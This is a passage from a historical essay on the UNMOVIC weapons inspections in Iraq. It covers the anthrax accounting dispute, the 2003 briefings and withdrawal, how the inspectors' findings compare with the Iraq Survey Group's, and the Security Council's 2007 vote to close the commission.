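Even so, this was UNMOVIC's most successful disarmament effort. The Council had set a range limit in kilometres, Iraq had handed over its test data, and the missiles were large objects that inspectors could count and watch being crushed. UNMOVIC expected Iraq to finish by the end of March, which was realistic because the remaining 25 missiles would have taken about six days at the rate Iraq had kept up since 1 March.

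### The missing anthrax

Accounting for Iraq's anthrax was much harder, because inspectors had to work out how much a secret programme had made twelve years earlier. Iraq declared that it had produced 8,445 litres, 20 of them in a laboratory in 1989 and the rest at its Al Hakam factory in 1990. It said it had put some into bombs and missile warheads and had destroyed everything in the summer of 1991.

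UNSCOM had tested the claim by calculating how much anthrax Iraq's fermenters could have produced and how much Iraq could have grown from the nutrients it could not account for. UNMOVIC later made its own estimate.

| Estimate | Litres of anthrax |
|---|---|
| Iraq's declared production | 8,445 |
| UNSCOM: possible production, from growth media | 15,000 to 25,000 |
| UNSCOM: possible production, from fermenter capacity | 22,000 to 39,000 |
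| UNMOVIC: declared production plus what Iraq probably made in January 1991 | about 15,400 |
| UNMOVIC: amount that Iraq may not have destroyed | about 10,000 |

The gap between Iraq's figure and UNSCOM's estimates ranges from about 6,600 to 30,600 litres, depending on the method. UNSCOM's estimates were upper limits on what Iraq could have made. A factory produces less than its capacity when its fermenters stand idle, a batch spoils, or the fermenters are used for another product.

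UNMOVIC's estimate of Iraq's anthrax production was more detailed. It accepted Iraq's figure for 1990, which an annual report from Al Hakam supported, but doubted Iraq's claim that it had made no anthrax in 1991. UNSCOM had found traces of anthrax on equipment at a vaccine plant in Al Daura, where, according to the annual report, nobody had made any in 1990. A senior Iraqi scientist had said that the plant's fermenters were running in early January 1991. Iraq was also preparing aircraft tanks to spray a biological agent, and filling 12 of these tanks would have taken more than 24,000 litres.

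UNMOVIC calculated that the fermenters at the two sites could have made about 7,000 litres in the first two weeks of 1991. This would have used about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, less than the 167 kilograms Iraq had reported lost or stolen. UNMOVIC also cited "credible information" that Iraq's total stock of biological agents was 7,000 litres larger than declared. It did not name the source, so outsiders could not check the most important part of the argument.

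The last step was to assess whether Iraq had destroyed its remaining bulk agent. Iraq said that about 3,400 litres were left after it filled its weapons, and adding 7,000 gives roughly the 10,000 litres in the table. It said that it had kept the agent at Al Hakam throughout the war and destroyed it there in July and August 1991. UNMOVIC thought that Iraq would have moved the agent before the war, because it was valuable and would be dangerous if bombed, and was unlikely to have brought it back to a site where inspectors might arrive any day. It therefore wrote of a "strong presumption" that Iraq had not destroyed about 10,000 litres, which "may still exist".

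The argument is careful up to that point, but its conclusion goes further than the evidence. Even if Iraq did not destroy the anthrax at Al Hakam that summer, it could have destroyed it elsewhere or at another time. The Iraq Survey Group later reported that Iraqis had dumped bulk anthrax in Baghdad in 1991, which suggests that this is roughly what happened. UNMOVIC had allowed for the possibility by asking Iraq for proof of any later destruction, but most readers were more likely to remember the figure of 10,000 litres than that request.

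Governments simplified the numbers further. The White House wrote that UNSCOM could not account for at least 2,160 kilograms of growth media, "enough to produce" 26,000 litres of anthrax, or three times what Iraq had declared. Iraq would have had an arsenal of that size only if it had used all the missing growth media to make anthrax, never destroyed the product and kept it usable for twelve years. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the arsenal would have been smaller or would not have existed.

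In February and March 2003 Iraq dug up the remains of bombs at Al Aziziyah, where it said it had destroyed 157 in 1991. Together with UNSCOM's earlier excavations, this accounted for 128, and liquid from two tested positive for anthrax. UN News reported that later laboratory work matched material from Al Aziziyah and Al Hakam to the strain that Iraq said it had used in weapons. These findings confirmed that Iraq had disposed of some of its anthrax where it claimed, but nobody could work out from the contaminated soil how many litres had gone into it. Iraq proposed a scientific method for measuring the quantities, but UNMOVIC's experts were not hopeful about it.

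Some other gaps mattered less than they appeared to. UNMOVIC judged that any botulinum toxin left from 1991 would no longer be active. It also expected 39 missing tonnes of a nerve agent ingredient to have become unusable, because the ingredient is corrosive and Iraq had stored it badly. Liquid anthrax was more worrying because the spores can survive for many years if stored properly.

In June 2003 Blix told the Council that banned items might exist, but that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion that something exists" just because it was unaccounted for. He did not think the gaps in the accounting cleared Iraq either. Iraq had a duty to present the items or prove that they were gone. Otherwise, other countries could not be confident that its programmes had ended.

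Perricos told the Council in 2007 that he and Blix had often spoken of an unavoidable "residue of uncertainty", the doubt that the Amorim panel had also expected to remain after any search. Long-term monitoring makes this doubt less dangerous because inspectors might notice if somebody tried to use what they had missed.

### Three briefings in six weeks

Blix's briefing of 27 January was severe. Besides the anthrax, he raised some 6,500 chemical bombs, containing about 1,000 tonnes of agent, that were unaccounted for in Iraq's records, and information about the nerve agent VX that conflicted with what Iraq had said. He also complained that Iraqi scientists would not speak to inspectors in private.

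On 14 February, Blix reported more progress to the Council (*Report by Hans Blix*, 2003). He said the Mosul office was working and all eight helicopters were fully operational, after a dispute over carrying Iraqi escorts into the no-fly zones. Iraq had also become more active on old disarmament questions, extending the search commission's mandate to all banned items and setting up a second commission, under a former oil minister, to look for documents. On the day of the briefing, Iraq issued a decree forbidding private citizens and companies to make or import banned weapons, though UNMOVIC considered this inadequate on its own.

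In the report of 28 February, Blix distinguished cooperation on "process" from cooperation on "substance". Iraq had generally cooperated on process, by giving inspectors access and helping them get established, but it had produced little of substance, meaning weapons or convincing evidence. Blix found it "hard to understand" why Iraq had not taken its recent steps earlier, when they might already have produced results.

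On 7 March he told the Council that Iraqi initiatives had accelerated since the end of January. He welcomed them but said they did not amount to immediate cooperation and did not necessarily cover every relevant area. The destruction of the missiles was the only major change since his February report.

Each side on the Council could use this record, and Blix's reports did not settle the argument. Iraq was cooperating more every week, which favored continuing the inspections. But it was doing so only with a large army on its borders, four months after the Council had given it a final opportunity to comply, so there was reason to doubt that it would ever volunteer anything.

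At the same meeting the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, announced a draft resolution with a deadline of 17 March. UN News' *UK proposes 17 March deadline for Iraq* reported that, under the draft, Iraq would have failed to take its final opportunity unless the Council concluded that it was cooperating fully. Britain or the United States could veto any such conclusion, so the wording made failure the default. The sponsors never brought the draft to a vote.

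### Twelve tasks, and the time to finish them

UNMOVIC still had to give the Council the list of key remaining disarmament tasks that Resolution 1284 required. Its staff had begun with about 100 unresolved issues and grouped them into the 29 clusters of the March working document. They then chose 12 tasks, giving most weight to how dangerous each item would be if it existed. The tasks covered missiles and munitions, the main chemical agents, anthrax and botulinum toxin, possible undeclared agents such as smallpox, and any banned activity since 1998. Members of the College of Commissioners had individually advised on the choice, according to the draft programme, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *A Peaceful Path to Disarmament* (2003).

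UNMOVIC only partly met the Council's demand for precise tasks. It could define an issue, such as the fate of the anthrax, but found that it often could not list every way Iraq might resolve it. Its working document asked Iraq to present any remaining anthrax stocks or "provide evidence" of their destruction, and UNMOVIC would have had to judge how much evidence was enough. It also reserved the right to propose new tasks if new information appeared. Ekeus had predicted this difficulty when he resisted such lists at UNSCOM.

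The deadline for the programme was 27 March. South Africa asked for it sooner, hoping the Council could use the tasks as benchmarks for Iraq's cooperation, and Blix circulated the draft on 17 March.

In it, he estimated that the work would take "months rather than weeks or years", provided that Iraq cooperated actively. Iraq could hand over and destroy an existing weapon in days or weeks, but proving that a weapon no longer existed would take longer. Inspectors would have to study documents, analyse samples and interview witnesses. Long-term monitoring would follow once they had verified disarmament.

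The IAEA gave a firmer estimate. It had entered the period with no unresolved nuclear disarmament issues from before 1999, so its main question was whether Iraq had revived its nuclear programme while inspectors were away. It had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had done so, and it listed remaining actions for Iraq to complete within two to three months. Its inspectors had an easier job than UNMOVIC's because the IAEA had already accounted for Iraq's significant nuclear material.

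Blix's estimate of "months" was probably right for the missiles and for interviews with the people who had destroyed weapons in 1991, but it was too optimistic for some of the older chemical and biological questions. Perricos said in 2007 that more sampling, interviews and documents could have clarified a number of the open issues, but that others would have remained unresolved.

### The withdrawal

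Sources date the end of the inspections to either 17 March, when UNMOVIC carried out its last inspections and the UN ordered its international staff to leave, or 18 March, when the staff flew to Larnaca in Cyprus. The war began on 19 March.

Blix said that the Iraqi authorities cooperated fully with the departure. His staff took some sensitive equipment with them and sealed their offices in Baghdad. A few inspectors stayed in Larnaca to write their last reports, and those from the roster returned to their regular jobs.

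On 19 March Blix presented the work programme to the Council anyway. He said he felt sadness that three and a half months of work had not brought the assurances the Council needed and that no more time was available. The programme would take effect once the Council approved it, but he acknowledged that it now had "only limited practical relevance".

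## What was found after the invasion, and what it says about the redesign

UNMOVIC summed up its 16 weeks in Iraq in a report dated 30 May 2003. The inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or restarted its banned programmes, and no significant quantities of banned items from before the 1991 ceasefire. By then the United States and its allies controlled the country and were setting up a much larger search of their own.

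### A search with prisoners and captured files

During the invasion, a US military unit searched suspected sites one after another and found no weapons. The United States then created the Iraq Survey Group in May 2003. David Kay, a former IAEA inspector, was its civilian head but left after concluding that there was no stockpile. Charles Duelfer, who had been Butler's deputy at UNSCOM, succeeded him in January 2004. In *Finding the Truth*, Duelfer compared the group's task to a homicide investigation combined with a doctoral dissertation.

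At the end of February 2003 UNMOVIC had 84 inspectors in Iraq. The Survey Group had about 1,600 people, including support staff. The US ambassador, Zalmay Khalilzad, told the Security Council in 2007 that the group had 1,400 experts, but that figure probably includes many people who were not weapons specialists. The Acronym Institute put the number of experts at over 1,200.

The group's greatest advantage was that Saddam Hussein's government no longer existed. The United States held many of the people who had run the weapons programmes and, from December 2003, Saddam Hussein. One FBI agent questioned him for several hours a day over several months, while hundreds of linguists worked through captured documents.

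Looters had stripped many sites before the group's teams arrived, and few of its analysts had ever dealt with Iraqis. After American officials suggested in public that Iraqi scientists might face trial, those who were still free began to avoid the group.

UNMOVIC never saw the Survey Group's interview records, supporting documents or site reports, as Perricos told the Council, so it could only compare its own conclusions with the group's published ones. The two searches were also not fully independent, because the Survey Group began with a list of more than 500 sites, including those the UN had monitored, and some of its analysts were former UN inspectors.

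### Weapon by weapon

| | UN inspectors, by June 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 and 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No restarted programme found; 18 undeclared empty warheads | Iraq destroyed its hidden stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of later production |
| Biological | No restarted programme found; about 10,000 litres of anthrax in doubt | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992, and probably its bulk agent; no sign of a programme after 1996 |
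| Missiles | Al Samoud 2 ruled illegal | No sign of Scuds kept after 1991; designs for longer-range missiles, none in production |
| Nuclear (IAEA) | No evidence or plausible indication of a revived programme | Iraq's ability to restart had decayed since 1991 |
| Intent | No finding | Saddam Hussein meant to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended |

The Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), written for the Director of Central Intelligence, explained what had misled American analysts before the war. Duelfer and his staff investigated 11 depots with suspected links to chemical weapons and found other plausible explanations for the activity there. They found that there had been no chemical weapons activity at Musayyib, the depot analysts had thought most suspicious. Blix had offered the same kind of innocent explanation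 when Powell showed the Council pictures of a depot.

The two bodies also largely agreed about Iraq's chemical industry. UNMOVIC had inspected all the key plants and judged that Iraq could adapt several of them to make weapons. The Survey Group thought that Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months. A former Iraqi expert said nerve agent would take two years, provided that Iraq could import the ingredients.

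UNMOVIC did miss some things. Iraq's intelligence service had run undeclared laboratories that developed poisons for assassinations and, until the mid-1990s, tested them on people. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Biological Warfare*, neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC knew that the laboratories existed. The group found no evidence that anyone had made chemical or biological weapons in them, although Iraqi officials or looters had cleared out many of the sites first. An Iraqi official had also kept seed stocks, small samples for growing a biological agent, until the group recovered them in 2003.

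UNMOVIC was right to disbelieve Iraq's account of its anthrax. Staff of the old programme told the Survey Group that they had destroyed the bulk agent in mid-1991, but admitted hiding details of how they moved and disposed of it. Until the invasion, Iraq kept giving the UN information it knew was false, but it seems to have been covering up the earlier disposal rather than a surviving stock.

The Survey Group had more resources than the UN inspectors but did little to close the remaining gaps. The UN's digging had accounted for 128 of Iraq's 157 declared biological bombs. The Survey Group kept digging at the same site, found no further remains, and judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132. It also examined two captured trailers that American officials had suspected were mobile biological weapons plants, and concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built them to make hydrogen.

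UNMOVIC (2004) compared the Iraq Survey Group's account of Iraq's missile purchases with its own and found that they "correlate well". The Survey Group added that Iraq had drawn up plans for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, though only one reportedly got past the design phase.

Scud missiles show how gaps in Iraq's records could lead to inflated estimates of its weapons. In October 2002 the CIA judged from gaps in Iraq's reports to UNSCOM that Iraq was hiding up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service. UNSCOM had left only two imported missiles and seven Iraqi-made ones unaccounted for. After the war the Iraq Survey Group recovered Iraqi papers that listed the serial numbers of all 819 imported missiles. The group's *Resolving the Retained Scud-Variant Missile Question* notes that Iraq had reportedly never shown these papers to the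 UN. They might have settled the matter years earlier.

Kerr's *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain* reported that the addendum the CIA released in April 2005 upheld these conclusions but warned about missing scientists and equipment. Some doubt remained. According to RFE/RL, Duelfer had told the US Senate in October 2004 that he could not definitively answer every question about retained stocks, although he judged that there were none. The Council could not reasonably have expected certainty from UNMOVIC if an occupying power with Saddam Hussein in custody could not reach it.

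### The question of intent

Duelfer's main addition was his argument, in the introduction to the 2004 report, that Saddam Hussein gave up his weapons in 1991 as a "tactical retreat" to get sanctions lifted, and meant to preserve the knowledge needed to make them again (Iraq Survey Group). As sanctions weakened after 1996, Saddam put money into industries that could support a new programme.

The evidence that Iraq planned to restart its weapons programmes is mostly testimony. Senior officials were convinced that the programmes would restart, but the Survey Group found no document recording a plan. Duelfer replied that nobody should expect one, because the president's subordinates survived by guessing his wishes. This is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to disprove, and Duelfer himself warned that those subordinates often did not know the truth. The findings also differed by weapon type,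 and the group saw no sign that the president was interested in biological weapons from the mid-1990s onward.

UNMOVIC could not have questioned Saddam Hussein in custody, and the Security Council had not asked it to predict what he would do after sanctions ended. The Council had relied on ongoing monitoring to deal with Iraq's future intentions, but UNMOVIC never got the full monitoring system running.

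### Why UNMOVIC was right

UNMOVIC's conclusion was correct, but this does not prove that UNMOVIC was good at finding weapons, because there were hardly any to find. Suppose that one inspectorate has a 90 percent chance of finding a stockpile if it exists, and another has a 20 percent chance. In a country without a stockpile, both will correctly report that they found nothing. But the first report is much stronger evidence, because it should cut the odds of a hidden stockpile to a tenth of what they were, while the second should cut them only to four-fifths.

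Those percentages are invented, and nobody can work out UNMOVIC's true figure from Iraq alone. Among smaller items, it found smuggled missile engines and undeclared warheads but missed the laboratories and the seed stocks. A weapons factory would have been harder to hide than a few vials, so UNMOVIC would presumably have been more likely to find one.

So little was left mainly because of what happened between 1991 and 1998. The 1991 war wrecked Iraq's chemical weapons programme, and Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in the months that followed. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of much of the rest, including the Al Hakam factory in 1996. Until 1998 its monitoring also made it risky for Iraq to use civilian plants for secret work. In an article reposted by Global Policy Forum, the Washington Post reporters Dana Priest and Walter Pincus also credited the war and the UN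 inspections that followed.

In 1999 the Amorim panel concluded that the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes was gone. UNSCOM had achieved this with borrowed staff and a chairman whom the Council barely supervised. UNMOVIC's most important finding was that the panel's conclusion still held four years later.

The American military threat best explains why UNMOVIC could inspect Iraq at all. As Duelfer noted, Iraq faced no further penalty for ignoring Resolution 1284. It accepted inspectors only after President Bush's speech to the UN in September 2002, when the United States was building up its forces. But the threat did not stop Iraqi officials from hiding information. According to the Iraq Survey Group, a former senior official said that the head of Iraq's military industries had restricted access for the people compiling the December 2002 declaration, so they left out some missile work. Several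 others admitted destroying documents to keep them from the UN.

The effect of the new powers in Resolution 1441 is harder to see, since the private interviews produced little. But the resolution also made the threat against Iraq official, so nobody can clearly separate the effect of its legal text from the effect of the troops on Iraq's border.

That leaves the redesign of 1999. UN contracts and the rules on intelligence gave inspectors less reason to shape their reports for a government. Two comparisons suggest, however, that an inspectorate could get the right answer without those reforms:

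- The Council left the IAEA's part of the work largely as it was in 1999, and the IAEA's finding on Iraq's nuclear programme was at least as accurate as UNMOVIC's findings. The comparison is imperfect, because the IAEA already had its own permanent staff and its nuclear task was easier.
- The Survey Group broke almost every rule that Blix had written. American, British and Australian officials staffed it, and it was directly connected to their intelligence databases. It still reported that its own governments had been wrong.

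Duelfer said that the only instruction George Tenet, the director of the CIA, gave him was to "find the truth", and that everyone involved knew a politically tainted report would be worse than none. The group was credible largely because its conclusion embarrassed the governments that paid for it. An inspectorate cannot rely on this for credibility, because its findings will often suit somebody. UNMOVIC's independence therefore probably did more to make its reports believable than to make them correct, but it still did not convince Washington.

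UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq with the new staff rules, Resolution 1441 and an army on the border all in place. A fair test of the redesign would have needed them to enter in 2000, with the new rules but without the resolution or the army.

### What critics and defenders can claim

Critics of the inspections can point out that UNMOVIC reported finding no evidence of banned programmes but did not report that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq was lying to the inspectors about its past, and UNMOVIC did not get most of the private interviews that might have exposed the lies. On this view, UNMOVIC was lucky that the laboratories it missed held nothing worse.

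The critics' argument from intent supports keeping inspectors in Iraq for a long time, but it gives little reason to dismiss what they reported in 2003. Khalilzad told the Council that Iraq could have set up an elementary biological weapons programme within a month or less, which is the short end of the Survey Group's range of a few weeks to a few months. But the group found no sign that Iraq was doing so, and it said Iraq was waiting for sanctions to end before acting on its plans.

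Defenders of the redesign can compare the inspectors' findings with those of the US intelligence agencies. The agencies' joint National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 wrongly held that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, had mobile biological factories and probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. By March 2003 the inspectors, with a small fraction of the Survey Group's staff, had looked for these things and found none.

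The Acronym Institute went further and wrote that the Survey Group had confirmed Blix's February 2003 assessment. The Survey Group did confirm what Blix had found, but the Institute left out UNMOVIC's "strong presumption" about the anthrax, which Blix published three weeks later.

The best argument for inspections may come from Duelfer's account of why the agencies failed. He wrote that in the 1990s American analysts came to depend on the UN inspectors' data, which were more detailed than anything else they had, and did not develop their own sources. When the inspections stopped in 1998, the agencies lost their main source of information but continued to make confident judgements.

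### Why the findings did not prevent the war

In September 2002, two months before UNMOVIC entered Iraq, the Pentagon brought former UNSCOM inspectors together to advise on how to search for weapons after an invasion. Duelfer described such plans as preparation for "the confirmation of Iraq's possession" of them. People who were already sure the weapons existed could take an empty site as evidence that Iraq had hidden them well. Saddam Hussein made this easier by leaving it unclear whether Iraq had the weapons, which he later said he did to deter Iran.

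Washington and London also framed the question so that UNMOVIC's findings could not settle it in Iraq's favour. Resolution 1441 demanded full and immediate cooperation, so a government could accept everything Blix reported and still conclude that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity to comply.

In March 2003 nobody could prove that the inspectors were right. The proof came 18 months later, from a search that only the invasion had made possible. Blix had wanted months more for inspections, but Duelfer thought the United States could not have kept the army it had assembled in place for long. The Iraq Inquiry concluded in 2016 that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options for disarmament.

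## Four years without inspections, and the vote to close

UNMOVIC remained in existence for more than four years after its last inspection. On 22 May 2003 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1483, which lifted the trade sanctions on Iraq without waiting for inspectors to certify that it had disarmed (PBS, 2003). Fourteen members voted in favour and Syria was absent. The Council said only that it intended to "revisit" UNMOVIC's mandate.

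The United States and Britain had promised the Council in a letter of 8 May that they would disarm Iraq themselves. They sent the Iraq Survey Group to do it and never let UNMOVIC back in. Blix left at the end of June, and Demetrius Perricos ran the commission as acting chairman until it closed.

UNMOVIC legally existed for about 2,750 days, from 17 December 1999 to 29 June 2007. It waited 1,076 days for Iraq to let it in, then carried out inspections there for 111 days, or 4 percent of the total. The remaining 1,564 days, more than half the total, came after the inspectors had left.

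### Satellite pictures and scrapyards

The staff in New York could no longer visit the sites they had monitored, so they compared satellite images with their records. RFE/RL's *UN Mulls Continuing WMD Monitoring Regime* reported that, as of February 2005, UNMOVIC had examined 353 sites that once held relevant equipment and materials, and about 90 of them had been stripped or razed. The images could show that a building was gone, but not whether its machines had been moved to another factory, taken to a looter's yard or melted down.

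Some of the metal had left Iraq. In 2004 UNMOVIC's experts found an SA-2 missile engine, the type Iraq had used in the Al Samoud 2, in a scrapyard in Rotterdam, and then found 20 more in Jordan. The engines helped show what was happening to Iraq's old weapons plants, but they accounted for very little of the missing equipment. In June 2007 Perricos told the UN Security Council that UNMOVIC had lost track of more than 7,900 dual-use items, "except for the few found outside Iraq".

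The technical studies increasingly dealt with small quantities of chemical and biological agents. UNMOVIC had inherited a monitoring system designed to catch a government making weapons on a military scale. A few litres of a toxic agent would hardly matter to an army but could be very useful to an armed group, and looters had opened many of the places where such a group might look for it. By 2007 insurgents were reportedly using explosives to disperse chlorine, which the UN had monitored in Iraq before the war. UNMOVIC included a longer study of the problem in the annex to its last quarterly report.

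The staff also worked on a system for verifying missiles and drones, kept training the inspectors on the roster, and compiled a history of Iraq's weapons programmes. In mid-2006 they gave Iraq extensive information for the inventory of old chemical weapons it would have to submit when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. This was probably the most practical help UNMOVIC gave the new Iraqi government.

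Perricos continued to report every three months. UNMOVIC produced 29 quarterly reports in all, 16 of them after the May 2003 report that summed up its inspections.

The IAEA kept slightly more access than UNMOVIC. Neither could use its Council mandate after March 2003, but the IAEA also had a safeguards agreement with Iraq under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that agreement, its inspectors checked the nuclear material left at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research site, once a year from 2003 to 2006. UNMOVIC's rights came only from Council resolutions, and two of the governments occupying Iraq had vetoes on the Council.

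### The cost, and Iraq's objection to paying

Samir Sumaidaie, Iraq's ambassador to the UN, told the Council in March 2005 that UNMOVIC and the IAEA's Iraq operation had become "irrelevant". His government put UNMOVIC's cost at $12 million a year. In July he complained to The Washington Times (2005) that Iraq was paying a large bureaucracy to do nothing: "They go to courses and keep looking at photos."

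UNMOVIC then had 47 professional staff. By the end of 2006 it had 34 at headquarters and had given up half its office space in Cyprus, according to the UN Board of Auditors' *Report of the Board of Auditors* (2007). The auditors found that it had spent about $11 million that year. Their figure for 2005 was $31.7 million, but this is so far above Iraq's estimate that it probably covers the two-year budget period of 2004 and 2005.

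Under the oil-for-food programme, UNMOVIC received 0.8 percent of Iraq's oil revenue, according to UN News' *At Iraq's request, Security Council transfers funds to nuclear watchdog agency*. The payments stopped when the programme ended in November 2003, but they had been far more than a commission waiting in New York could spend. By 2005 more than $345 million had accumulated, and this surplus funded UNMOVIC long after sanctions ended.

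The Council returned much of this money while UNMOVIC was still operating. About $200 million went back to Iraq in 2005, and some $20 million went toward Iraq's overdue contributions to the UN. In November 2006 Iraq's foreign minister, Zebari (2006), asked for another $40 million to construct a new building for Iraq's UN mission and repair its existing ones, and the Council agreed. UNMOVIC still had $66.4 million at the end of that year, enough for about six more years at its current rate of spending. Interest had covered almost half of its costs in 2006.

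Iraq's money protected UNMOVIC from governments that might have withheld contributions, but it also removed their usual reason to ask whether the work was still worth paying for. Iraq had no vote, and it could fairly complain that Saddam Hussein's successors were paying for a commission that could not visit the country.

### A mandate with no end date

Resolution 1284 had set no expiry date for UNMOVIC, so the commission would continue until the Council voted to end it. That required a resolution with at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members.

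A permanent member can use its veto to keep an existing measure in force, which the American lawyer David Caron called a "reverse veto". In the 1990s the term described how the United States and Britain could maintain the embargo on Iraq. According to MERIP (1995), a publication on Middle Eastern politics, nobody could modify the sanctions until all five permanent members agreed that Iraq had met the Council's aims, as each member defined them. After 2003 the United States and Britain wanted to close UNMOVIC, and Russia could use its veto to stop them.

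But Russia could not get the inspectors back into Iraq. UNMOVIC still had every legal right that Resolution 1284 had given it, but American and British forces controlled the country at first, and the United States could veto any new demand for access. So each side could block what the other wanted. *Update Report No. 10* from Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, describes how the commission kept reporting "without any substantial functions".

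The sponsors did not bring a closing resolution to a vote until they knew it would pass, so no permanent member vetoed one. Security Council Report attributes the delay to disagreements over how to end the mandate. Some members did not want to give up international oversight before Iraq had a legitimate government. Others disagreed about whether to rely on the Iraq Survey Group's findings and whether the UN should keep UNMOVIC's expertise.

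American diplomats partly blamed Perricos for the delay in closing UNMOVIC. Four days after the vote, the US Mission to the UN wrote in a cable to Washington, *Security Council Votes to Terminate Unmovic* (2007), that members had agreed for at least two years that UNMOVIC had no role left in Iraq, but that Perricos had lobbied to keep it open. He may well have done so, though he also told the Council repeatedly that it should revisit the mandate. He had no vote, so his lobbying could only have mattered because at least one permanent member was already reluctant to close the commission.

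### Two bodies that expired

An open-ended mandate was not unusual. Galbraith (2021), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, found that the Council had almost always either set no conditions for ending a resolution or given it an expiry date. The exception she examined was the 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, which let any one of seven countries end its main provisions. Britain, France and Germany used that power in 2025 to restore UN sanctions on Iran, despite Russian and Chinese objections.

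The veto protected UNMOVIC because any permanent member could block a resolution to close it. But when a body's mandate expires on a set date, its supporters must pass a new resolution to keep it, and one permanent member can end it by voting no. Russia did this twice to bodies investigating its allies or partners.

In 2015 the Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. It worked with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. A panel of experts, created in 2009, reported on violations of the UN sanctions on North Korea.

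| | UNMOVIC | Syria investigation | North Korea panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of mandate | No end date | About a year at a time | About a year at a time |
| Final vote | To close: 14 for, none against, Russia abstaining | To extend: 12 for, Russia and Bolivia against, China abstaining | To extend: 13 for, Russia against, China abstaining |
| Mandate ended | June 2007 | November 2017 | April 2024 |
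| Replacement | None | A team at the OPCW | A team formed by 11 governments outside the UN |

Russia vetoed the renewal of the Syria investigation three times in less than four weeks. The last draft would have extended it by only 30 days. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible for attacks in Syria, and it set up its own investigation team. No country has a veto at the OPCW, so the new team was better protected than the original investigation, but the decision took seven months and the team took longer to start work.

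The North Korean case had a weaker outcome. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. It can publish evidence, but Russia and China are not members and can dismiss it as a group of North Korea's opponents. The sanctions have no end date, so they remain in force without the UN panel that used to report on them.

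The North Korea panel had no right to inspect North Korea and, like UNMOVIC after 2003, worked largely from satellite pictures, information from governments and goods found abroad. Russia still thought it worth closing, which suggests that an investigating body without access can matter if it has current violations to report. UNMOVIC, by contrast, had mainly old questions about a government that no longer existed.

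Changing the veto is not a realistic remedy. Security Council Report (2026) expects it to keep roughly its present form for the foreseeable future. The drafters of a mandate can still decide whether a further vote will be needed to end it or to continue it.

### Whose word would close the file

By early 2005 Council members were mostly discussing how to close UNMOVIC. Brazil's ambassador, who presided over the Council that March, wanted to wait for an elected Iraqi government that could take part in the talks. In October 2005 Iraqis approved a constitution that committed the country to its international obligations on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and in December they elected a parliament. These votes largely resolved the concern about whether Iraq had a legitimate government. Iraq asked the Council to end the mandate in March 2005, in November 2006 and again in April 2007.

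The harder problem was who should tell the Council that Iraq had disarmed. The United States and Britain wanted the closing resolution to refer to the Survey Group's report. Russia objected that UNMOVIC had never seen the evidence behind that report, and wanted UNMOVIC to produce a final report itself. In March 2005, Perricos had already asked whether the Survey Group's findings were final or whether someone independent should make an assessment.

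Russia had a reasonable argument. The Council had given UNMOVIC the job of judging Iraq's disarmament, and the two governments now offering a judgement had invaded Iraq over the weapons in question. But UNMOVIC probably could not have certified anything without returning to Iraq or reading the Survey Group's interviews and site reports. According to the US cable, Russia asked for the classified parts of the Survey Group's report, and the sponsors did not provide them.

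Both sides probably also cared about what a certificate would imply about the war. After the vote, Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained that the resolution did not make clear whether Iraq had banned weapons in March 2003. A formal UN finding that it had none would have embarrassed Washington and London, although the Survey Group had already published much the same conclusion.

On 15 May 2007 the US ambassador, Zalmay Khalilzad, spoke of an "emerging consensus" to end the mission, as Arms Control Today's *Security Council May Close Iraq Inspection Unit* reported. The permanent members were then drafting the resolution. They avoided settling the dispute over a final report by having Perricos and an IAEA representative brief the Council orally before the vote. The American cable describes the briefings as a way to close UNMOVIC without a written "final report".

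### Resolution 1762 and the vote

The United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) includes the full text of the resolution. The resolution immediately ended the mandates of UNMOVIC and the IAEA's Iraq office. It reaffirmed Iraq's disarmament obligations, urged Iraq to join the treaties it had not yet joined, and invited it to report on its progress within a year. Other paragraphs dealt with the archives and the remaining money.

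The Council recognised that the inspectors' work was "no longer necessary to verify Iraqi compliance", but it did not declare that Iraq had disarmed. It attached two letters. In one, the American and British foreign ministers wrote that "all appropriate steps" had been taken to secure or eliminate Iraq's known banned weapons and all known elements of its programmes. The word "known" limited this assurance considerably, because the dispute was about items that nobody could find. The letter also drew attention to the Survey Group's report, which gave the sponsors the reference they wanted, though in an annex.

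In the other letter, Zebari wrote that Iraq had no banned weapons or programmes and that the mandates no longer had any legal or technical grounds. He promised further steps on treaties and export controls, and asked for UNMOVIC's remaining money.

The Council met for less than an hour and a half on the morning of 29 June 2007, Perricos's last working day at the UN. He told the members that it was up to them to decide whether they could accept the remaining uncertainty.

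Several Council members voted for the resolution despite reservations. South Africa would have preferred to close the mandate "on the basis of a United Nations report", and said the resolution did not make clear what would happen to the sensitive archives or the roster of experts. Indonesia had wanted a technical assessment, before the vote, of how much the open issues mattered.

France gave the fullest reasons for accepting the gaps. Its ambassador, Jean-Marc de La Sablière, said that UN inspections had eliminated the banned programmes and that only "a low level of uncertainty" remained. Iraq now had a sovereign government, and he thought so little uncertainty no longer justified such exceptional monitoring. In supporting closure, he treated the acceptable level of risk as a political judgement, much as the Amorim panel had in 1999.

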